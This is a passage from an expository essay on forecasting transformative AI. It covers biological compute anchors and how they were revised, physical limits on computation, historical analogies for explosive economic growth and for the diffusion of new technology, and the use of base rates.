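| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Like one brain growing up, with a large correction | 10^28 | 5% |
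| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Few parameters, very slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Like all nervous systems in history | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra told Filan that the whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should still be very uncertain after reading her report.

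To get a date, Cotra projected how much computation a single project could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that every two to three years better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave an 8% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

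### How the forecast looked by 2026

A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs matter most. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. A target of 10^34, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, is 11 orders of magnitude higher. Her rates for prices, algorithms and spending multiply to

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 a year.

At that pace, covering 11 orders of magnitude takes 11 / log₁₀(2.5), or about 28 years, which leads to 2048.

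The actual pace was much faster. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. The computation in the largest training runs was growing 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient. Together these give 10.7-fold growth a year, which would cover 11 orders of magnitude in less than 11 years, ending around 2031. Making the target a hundred times higher would add only two years at this pace, so a large mistake about the brain matters less than a moderate mistake about the growth rate.

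Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected 3.6-fold growth. That is more than Cotra's own rates imply, but only a third of the actual growth. Both were nearly right about spending and chip prices. The largest error was in algorithms, which Cotra had said she'd spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress on a transformative system because it would be a harder problem. Alexander thinks harder problems should see faster progress, since an easy task has fewer improvements left to find.

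When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can check this corrected forecast against the outcome yet, because economic growth has not sped up tenfold.

Some of the anchors can already be tested against experience. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, more than the uncorrected lifetime figure, and it did not transform the economy. The higher anchors are harder to test because nobody has trained a model with anything like 10^32 operations. Alexander nevertheless considers the shortest horizons ruled out, since AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not good enough. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. But Cotra's horizon refers to how long it takes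 to learn from an attempt. A system might learn to do a day's work from feedback on much shorter pieces, so METR's measurements don't show which of her anchors was right.

Cotra's own median had moved to 2040 by 2022. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster. So she may have changed her mind for reasons other than the error that best explains the model's late date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

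Newer forecasts rely less on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that uses the length of the tasks AI can complete to estimate how much computation AI needs. The forecasters first try to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts its arrival in 2028 if events keep moving at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. These forecasts depend on whether the measured trend in task length continues and on what length is enough for an Automated Coder, but not on how many operations a synapse performs.

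### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach in 2021. He expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, but his main objection was that nobody could work out the date from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the long dispute that followed.

Yudkowsky used Moravec's 1988 forecast as a warning. Moravec had estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator exceeded that speed in 2002, running at about 3.6 × 10^13 operations a second, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010. Cotra thought forecasts like Moravec's failed because they counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to find the program. Yudkowsky thought that adding an estimate for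 training repeated the mistake with a different number.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. The brain is evidence of how much computing power evolution's peculiar design needs, and engineers are unlikely to use the same design. Yudkowsky compared dating AI by the brain's computing power to dating it by the brain's energy use. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should have arrived when people learned to supply a computer with 20 watts.

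He also argued that such estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and seldom forget the ones they have, so the amount needed by the most efficient known method falls over time. Someone who assumes today's method will therefore usually overestimate what the first successful project needs. Cotra had included gradual improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected a change of method that no steady rate of improvement could represent.

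### What the replies leave standing

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's estimate worked better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction of how people would build AI. If a method that would work becomes affordable, somebody will probably use it or a cheaper one. Cotra made the same argument in her report. She thought the probabilities from her model were too high in the near term, when data or regulation might hold projects back, and too low in the long term, when people would have had time to find other methods.

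Karnofsky also thought the comparison with watts was unfair, because AI systems had improved regularly as developers used more computation, and no similar pattern held for electrical power. He was more impressed by Moravec than Yudkowsky was. Most people in 1988 wouldn't have taken human-level AI seriously at all, so he thought predicting it a few decades too early was better than the usual dismissal. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky drew more modest conclusions from the anchors. He wrote that networks comparable in size to the brain would probably appear within about a decade, and that even some of the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

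An upper limit of this kind holds only if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for its successor, GPT-4. That now looks wrong, because developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 with descendants of the same design, although they also added new kinds of training and let the models reason for longer before answering.

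The evolution anchor gives a much weaker limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra's total leaves out the environment. Animals evolved in a world of food, predators and other animals, and a computer repeating the process would have to simulate enough of that world for intelligence to be useful. This could take far more computation than simulating the nervous systems, so 10^41 operations might not be enough.

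These replies don't refute Yudkowsky's central point that the brain's computation doesn't set a minimum for other designs, which Carlsmith had already made with his bridge analogy. Yudkowsky also seems to have been right that Cotra's forecast was too late, since most of the newer forecasts are earlier. But so far no radically different method has been needed. Alexander notes that existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, along fairly smooth trends of the kind Yudkowsky distrusted.

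### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics does set a minimum for one part of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is again Boltzmann's constant. At a body temperature *T* of 310 kelvin, this is about 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that spent all its 20 watts on erasing bits could therefore erase at most

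20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second.

This is nearly seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, but the two numbers measure different things. Only some operations erase information. Flipping a bit (0 to 1, or 1 to 0) erases nothing, because you can work out the input from the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of the other three pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally common, the gate erases about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

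Arithmetic operations usually erase several bits. Adding two eight-bit numbers and keeping only the sum, for example, erases about eight. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, allow ten bits per operation to include the intermediate steps. On that assumption, 20 watts could power at most about 6.7 × 10^20 operations a second. A computer that kept one of the original numbers alongside the sum could recover the other by subtraction, so it would have erased nothing, and Landauer's limit would not apply to that step. Engineers call this *reversible computing*. It would need extra memory to hold what an ordinary computer erases, and the computer would have to clear that memory or run the calculation backwards before reusing the memory.

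Carlsmith used the Landauer limit to estimate an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. The bound holds only if a computer needs no more than about one operation for every bit the brain erases.

At 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues put current chips at about 10^13, a fifth as many. But Carlsmith's range for the brain is so wide that chips could already be 20 times as efficient as the brain, or still be only 1/500 as efficient. The limit for ordinary computing is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 600,000 times the central estimate for the brain, so the brain is a poor guide to how efficient computers could become.

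### How much room AI has left

Davidson and colleagues used this limit in what they call a rough research note on how far AI could improve. They measured progress in *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. A program that learns the same thing with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
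|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 (range 10^9 to 10^17) |
| Chips, with current kinds of technology | About 200 |
| Chips, near the Landauer limit | About 10^6 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | About 10^5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | A further 10^9 |

The software estimate started from the lifetime anchor. It assumed that training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10^29 operations, while a human learns with 10^24. If an operation in GPT-6 was about as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The estimate then added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people aren't ideal learners. Humans spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search, and some people learn much more than others from similar experience.

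The software estimate of 13 orders of magnitude is the largest for any single kind of improvement short of collecting all the Sun's energy, and also the least certain. Its first five orders of magnitude depend on a guess about GPT-6. That part of the estimate also assumes that a child starts from nothing, although a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. The rest of the estimate comes from judgments about learning, which can't be checked against a known limit as the figure for chips can. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, as much as the whole software estimate.

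The estimate for producing more chips is based on physical quantities, but it may be somewhat high. It assumes that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1% to 0.3%, could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth will provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Binder's figure for covering all land with solar film is only about 330 times current energy use, which would reduce the estimate from five orders of magnitude to four.

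On these figures, better software and chips together could raise effective compute by 19 orders of magnitude, and more chips on Earth would raise the total to 24. These estimates describe the limits of progress but don't show how quickly it could reach them. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years. AI that speeds up research could shorten this, but the authors acknowledge that diminishing returns could stop progress long before the limit.

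### Human performance as a ceiling

Even with much faster computation, AI could in principle stop near human level if it learned only by imitating people, but developers can also train a system on the results of its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, without studying any human games. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

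More recent results come from less restricted tasks. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. In April 2025, an autonomous drone built at Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in races in Abu Dhabi. The best human performance was therefore not a ceiling for contest programming or drone racing.

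An AI that outperforms the best people on average can still do worse in some situations. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program much stronger than any professional. He exploited a weakness found by another computer program, surrounding the Go program's stones in an unusual pattern that it failed to recognise as a threat.

Errors in the answer key can also put a ceiling on some tests. If the people who wrote the key got 3% of the answers wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and might rank below one that had learned to make the same mistakes.

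AI has not yet replaced the people who develop software at the leading AI companies, even though it can beat excellent programmers in a contest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still treats the Automated Coder as a forecast. Contest entrants get a precisely stated problem and a verdict within minutes. Software engineers also have to work out what to build and keep it running as customers' needs change. It can take months to find out whether they chose well, so an AI system gets far fewer chances to learn from the results.

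## Past economic and evolutionary transitions as analogies

Forecasters also compare AI with past economic and evolutionary transitions. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster than before, and humans overtook every other animal in a short time by evolutionary standards. But electric motors took about 40 years to transform American factories. Because the past includes both fast and slow transitions, citing one of them proves little unless we can say why AI should resemble it.

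### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some ways and that one has a further feature, and we infer that the other has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and people showed that it did.

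A long list of similarities isn't enough to make an analogy strong. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. But he had little reason to think that moons or rotation produce life, so these similarities hardly supported his conclusion.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for arguments by analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities, these must be causally connected to the further feature being inferred, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. The philosopher Paul Bartha later relaxed the requirement of a known cause. He requires a clear connection of some kind between the similarities and the further feature in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection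 in the new one.

Some differences make an analogy stronger. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, even though Mars was warmer then and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

The strength of the claim that the analogy is meant to support also matters. "Plausible" can mean that something has a certain probability, or only that it deserves further investigation. Showing that growth might speed up again requires much less evidence than showing that world output will double every three months.

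### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson has derived a doubling time of this kind from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the human past into periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he elsewhere calls growth modes. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output also doubled about every 900 years until industry reduced this to about 15 years, 60 times as fast.

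If another transition sped up growth by the same factor as the Industrial Revolution, the new doubling time would be

15 years / 60 = 0.25 years,

or three months. With farming's factor of 250, it would be about three weeks. Hanson's article gives a range of a week to a month, which is faster than these figures imply.

Part of the explanation is probably a model that Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted to estimates of world output over two million years. The model combines an old way of producing, *x*, with a new one, *y*:

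output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The economy switches to whichever mode produces more, abruptly if *a* is large and very gradually if *a* is close to zero. The best fit gives an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. On this account, we are still in the middle of the industrial transition, and the observed doubling time of 15 years reflects a mixture of slow farming growth and an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the speed-ups in the model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

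Hanson also tried modeling growth as a sum of four exponential curves. This required an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, so the speed-ups between modes differed greatly in size. The next mode's doubling time could then be anywhere from 18 days to four years. Depending on the model, the same history therefore gives a next doubling time between nine days and four years.

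Hanson preferred the model with the narrow range, but it did worse in his own test. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the following century. World output grew 37-fold. The other model, a sum of four curves, predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. A single test is weak evidence, but this one gives no reason to choose the forecast with the narrower range.

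The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. The preferred model then gives a date for the next transition of 1976 if industry lasts for as many doublings as farming did, 1996 if it lasts for as many as hunting did, and 2072 if it lasts for as many as the growth of animal brains before humans.

Having only two past transitions would be a problem even if the data were perfect. If the next speed-up is drawn at random from the same distribution as the two earlier ones, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so the next factor has only a one in three chance of lying between 60 and 250. Hanson also identifies no cause that would make the factors similar. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, which might explain when a transition happens but not how much faster growth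 becomes.

### Steps or a smooth acceleration

The early figures are also unreliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced a widely used population series for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found good evidence that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued an older trend. The evidence fits a single change, which won't necessarily recur, at least as well as it fits a long-running trend.

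A commenter on Garfinkel's work agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very poor. If the population estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, growth over the next 1,500 years may have been no faster than before. But the commenter saw more support for gradual acceleration in the data after 1500, which are better and which a sequence of steady exponential modes fits badly. A model with several modes also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

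Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, worked out a version of the gradual account. Apart from random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate *g* in this model rises with output *Y*:

g = s × Y^B,

where *s* is a constant and Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55. Every doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The following doublings would take about 13, nine and six years, and so on, and infinitely many of them would be over by about 2060. In Roodman's full model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

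Roodman recognises that this can't happen. He thinks the economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, so output could rise greatly or collapse.

Some economists doubt that growth is exponential even in ordinary times. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If a productivity index starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods.

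In Philippon's account, the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson's single industrial transition might therefore be three smaller ones, in which case no single event produced the factor of 60. But the two accounts measure different things, since Hanson uses total output, which also grows when there are more workers and machines.

One forecast based on the same kind of curve as Roodman's has already failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only around 1993. But according to an account of Roodman's work published by Open Philanthropy,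 the population growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved.

The forecast failed because the feedback loop that had accelerated growth stopped. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky describes how new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. In the twentieth century, richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to faster population growth.

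AI could restore this loop if it could do the work of researchers and other workers, because an economy can turn extra output into more computers and robots. This is a stronger analogy than Hanson's ratio because it is based on a cause that operated in the past, and we can state what AI would have to do for that cause to operate again. However, we can't infer from it how fast growth would be, since that depends on how long it takes to make the computers and robots and how much research each of them adds.

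### The fastest build-ups on record

Industrial history provides demonstrated speeds that don't depend on guesses about ancient populations. The table uses rounded figures.

| Build-up | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's output, 1955–1973 | About 9% a year | 8 years |
| China's output, 1978–2010 | About 10% a year | 7 years |
| US output, 1940–1943 | About 18% a year | 4 years |
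| Solar capacity worldwide, 2010–2024 | 40 to 1,900 gigawatts | 2.5 years |
| Electric cars in use worldwide, 2020–2024 | 10 million to 58 million | 1.6 years |
| US military aircraft built per year, 1940–1944 | 6,000 to 96,000 | 1 year |
| US merchant shipping built per year, 1941–1943 | 1.1 million to 19 million tons | 6 months |

Japan and China grew quickly because they invested a large share of their output and could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed. Japan's growth slowed sharply after 1973, when it had caught up with much of the technology abroad. Roodman treats such fast growth as temporary for this reason. The analogy with AI doesn't extend to catch-up growth, because the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. Heavy investment could still speed up growth, but AI would have to supply the better methods itself.

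Small countries can grow even faster with outside help. Guyana's output rose by more than 60% in 2022, about two years after it began producing oil offshore. That is twice the usual threshold for explosive growth. But the whole world couldn't grow this way, because Guyana relied on foreign companies for most of the money and expertise and on foreign shipyards for the production vessels.

The wartime figures are more interesting because the United States was already a leading industrial economy. Its annual production of military aircraft about tripled in 1941, then grew 2.5-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and only 12% in 1944. The aircraft were also getting heavier, so these numbers understate how much manufacturing increased.

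A lack of factories and tools limited production early on. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in spring 1941, and the first complete bombers came out in autumn 1942. The plant did not reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944. By then workers were scarce, and the armed forces soon needed fewer new aircraft.

Shipyards learned to build ships faster by repeating a simple design and welding large sections together before moving them to the slipway. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. Steel plate ran short in 1942, and output fell in 1944 as the need for cargo ships declined and yards switched to other types.

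These speeds are impressive, but an aircraft factory doesn't make aircraft factories. It can double its output because the rest of the economy sends it aluminium, tools and workers. Defence's share of American output rose from around 2% to about 40%, a little over four doublings, and even in principle it could have doubled only about once more.

Machine tools are a closer comparison with self-copying industry, since manufacturers need machine tools to make more of them. American production rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling roughly every 13 months. Much of this growth came from longer hours and extra shifts, and a little from higher prices. The industry also took materials and workers from elsewhere. The 13-month doubling time is similar to the estimates of about a year by Binder and Forethought for automated industry, but it shows only that machine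 tool production can grow this fast for three years.

Recruiting and training workers was a serious constraint during the war. If robots could do the work, this difference from the 1940s would strengthen the analogy. But somebody would still have to build the factories. Forethought first calculates that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year could pay for itself in five months. It then lengthens the doubling time to one to two years because factories usually take that long to build. This estimate doesn't include the savings from AI that replaces human planners and engineers, which Forethought expects to shorten the doubling time again.

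Solar panels and electric cars show what limits fast growth in peacetime. Solar capacity doubled every two years between 2000 and 2010, but between 2020 and 2024 doubling took nearly three years. By then, factories could make far more panels than customers installed, and growth was constrained more by grid connections, permits, limited storage and low midday electricity prices than by manufacturing. Growth in electric car sales is limited by the size of the car market. People bought about 17 million electric cars in 2024, and they buy only 80 to 90 million new cars of any kind each year. Two more doublings would cover most of the market, and after that electric car sales could grow only about as fast as car sales in general.

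Both products also replaced something people already used. A driver who buys an electric car doesn't need new roads, and a solar farm sells its electricity through existing cables and contracts. An economy that doubled every year would have to double its roads and cables too.

### From chimpanzees to humans

A different analogy concerns how suddenly AI might become more capable. Humans and chimpanzees diverged some six or seven million years ago. Human brains have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, but humans have changed the whole planet, and chimpanzees now survive mainly where people let them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this that relatively small improvements in minds can have enormous effects. If so, AI might improve gradually for years and then, after a few more changes, become vastly more powerful.

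The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution selected for having surviving offspring, not for the ability to build a civilisation. For most of its history, it selected only weakly for the ability to accumulate culture, meaning knowledge and skills passed between generations. Once selection favoured that ability, it could improve quickly. People who develop AI, by contrast, try to make it useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects them to find the useful abilities earlier, so that progress looks more continuous.

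In Hesse and Bartha's terms, Christiano accepts the similarities but points to a critical difference in what caused the jump. The argument then depends on why chimpanzees have so little culture. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered three explanations for this in his reply to Christiano.

Culture may not be very useful until an animal is already good at learning from others. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average for

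1 / (1 − p)

generations, counting the inventor's. At 90% accuracy this is ten generations, and at 95% it is 20. At 99% it is 100. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI might have a similar threshold even if developers aim for usefulness throughout. Ngo gave this a 40% chance of being the main explanation. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. The number of skills that a group can keep alive might then rise smoothly even if each one has a threshold.

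Ngo gave a 45% chance to an explanation that fits Christiano's view better. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and teaching mainly benefits others, so selection on individuals may have missed abilities that would have helped the whole group. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture needs complex mental skills that chimpanzees would have had to evolve first.

Ngo also doubted that people would avoid similar oversights. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after a critical book in 1969, and it took decades for them to dominate the field. If developers overlook a simple improvement while their computers become far more powerful, finding it later could produce a large jump. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, much as evolution produced science without selecting for it.

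Ngo put the chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture at about 50%, and the chance that people will keep pursuing all simple, powerful improvements to AI at about 30%. If Christiano's argument requires both and the two are independent, it has only a 15% chance of working. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting sudden gains, because he wasn't confident that these were the right questions. Another reader made a good case that they weren't, because Christiano can be right even if developers miss some simple improvements, as long as they select for usefulness more consistently than evolution selected for culture.

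So far, AI methods have improved along fairly smooth trends, which fits Christiano's view but doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has yet to reach. Even if there is such a threshold, we can't use the analogy to estimate how long the jump would take, because evolutionary time has no fixed equivalent in AI development. Six million years is 1% of the 600 million years since the first neurons. The most recent 1% of the 70 years of AI research lasted about eight months. If we measure by computation instead, and assume that total use has grown 3.6-fold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, the most recent 1% took about three days.

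### Electricity and the redesign of factories

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies that took decades to change the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. New methods can appear within months, but organisations change much more slowly. One of their main examples is electricity, for which they draw on work by the economic historian Paul David.

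Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1919 and more than three quarters by 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's station opened.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners put the machines that needed the most power close to the shaft, and often built several floors so that one engine could drive all the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine but kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

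The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. They also had to retrain workers and experiment to find the best arrangements. The old factories still ran, and it seldom made sense to demolish a good building just to change its power supply.

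This analogy meets Bartha's first condition well, because we know why adoption was slow. The benefits depended on changing buildings and reorganising work, which took much longer than installing a motor. The same would apply to AI if a company had to reorganise its work before AI could do much of it.

The strongest objection to the analogy with electrification is that an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, whereas very capable AI could study how a company works, plan a new organisation and do many of the jobs in it. It might not even need the old company's cooperation, because the AI's owners could start a new one. If AI can do the work that slowed down electrification, then the slow pace of electrification is not a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly.

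Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI would still have to learn how to do this work in real organisations. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so developers have to learn from actual use in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Companies may be unwilling to share the data. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, learning can go no faster than safe testing allows.

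This is a good answer for hospitals and old companies with complicated routines, but it is less convincing for new factories with simple products. Electrification went faster in industries that were expanding and building new plants, including tobacco and electrical machinery. An economy that doubled every year would have installed half its equipment within the past year, so old buildings would matter much less. But this helps only after growth has become fast, and the first automated factories would still have to compete for land, suppliers and customers in an economy built around people.

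### Choosing between the analogies

People who know all this history can still choose different analogies because they disagree about which causes will matter for AI. Those who think of AI as a new kind of worker will look to the loop between output, people and ideas, while those who think of it as a tool will look to electric motors. They may also be asking different questions. The 1890s are quite relevant to how AI will affect output in the next decade, but of little use for judging how fast an automated economy could eventually grow. Choosing a reference class for a base rate poses a similar problem.

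World growth figures will not show early on whether technological change will be fast. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. At first it adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice among the usual fluctuations. After about seven years it makes up a tenth of the economy and adds ten points. Until shortly before then, the statistics would roughly match the predictions of someone who expected slow diffusion.

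Measuring the small sector directly would be more informative. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He cautiously suggests that this was an early sign of industrial growth, but warns that most fast-growing activities slow down once they become large compared with the economy that supports them. Fast growth in sales of robots or chips is therefore weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence would be robots and automated factories that produced most of their own replacements, with a shrinking share of human labour and bought-in equipment, and doubled several times at the same pace.

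One test of the electricity analogy is how new companies perform. If the main obstacle is old buildings and habits, companies designed around AI from the start should soon produce far more per employee than established competitors and take business from them. If new companies also have to spend years learning each trade, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation becomes more likely. One test of the chimpanzee analogy is whether AI makes large, sudden gains in abilities that developers have long been trying hard to improve. A jump in an ability nobody had tried to improve would fit Christiano's explanation as well as Yudkowsky's.

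## Base rates for events that have never happened

A forecaster who doubts every historical analogy can count cases instead. World output has never grown by 30% in a year on record, so the base rate of explosive growth is zero. Turning that base rate into a probability requires further assumptions, and assumptions that sound reasonable give very different answers. Sceptics who conclude from the base rate that explosive growth is very unlikely are therefore relying on their choice of assumptions.

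### Where counting works

*Inside outside view*, an explainer on LessWrong, illustrates two ways to forecast with an imaginary project due in 30 days. Someone who expects to complete 20% of the project each day will forecast that it takes five days. This forecast takes the *inside view*, which starts from the workings of the case itself. But this person has finished every earlier project just before the deadline, so the *outside view*, which starts from the record of similar cases, gives a forecast of 30 days. Those similar cases are called the *reference class*.

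Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each decision as unique and ignore the statistics of earlier ones. They base their predictions on their plans, which makes them too optimistic. Kahneman had done this himself. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision making. The team expected to need about two years but took eight. After making that estimate, one member, Seymour Fox, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

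In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of this success "surely a fluke", and he didn't treat it as evidence for the method. He generally favours the outside view because a well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which we can then adjust for what we know about the case. For example, to guess a woman's height, you would start from the average for women in her city, then guess higher if you learned that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

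Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, made this practical for construction by collecting the results of large projects. In his original data, rail traffic was typically 51% below forecast, so planners had expected about twice as many passengers as came. *The outside view* instead gives 51% as the amount by which planners typically overestimate demand. Cost overruns were at most 40% for half of the rail projects and at most 57% for four fifths. In 2004, consultants applied these cost figures to a £255 million estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh. They calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The tram that opened in 2014 followed a different route and cost £776 million, so even a good reference class doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

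This method needs many cases, and the new case has to come from much the same process as the old ones. If a share *f* of *n* projects failed, the standard error of that share is

√(f × (1 − f) / n).

If 12 of 30 projects failed, the estimated failure rate is 40%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. If 120 of 300 failed, the standard error falls to about three points. But if an event has never happened, its observed frequency *f* is zero, and so is the standard error. After only three failed attempts, the formula would therefore give a success rate of zero with no uncertainty.

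### Laplace's rule of succession

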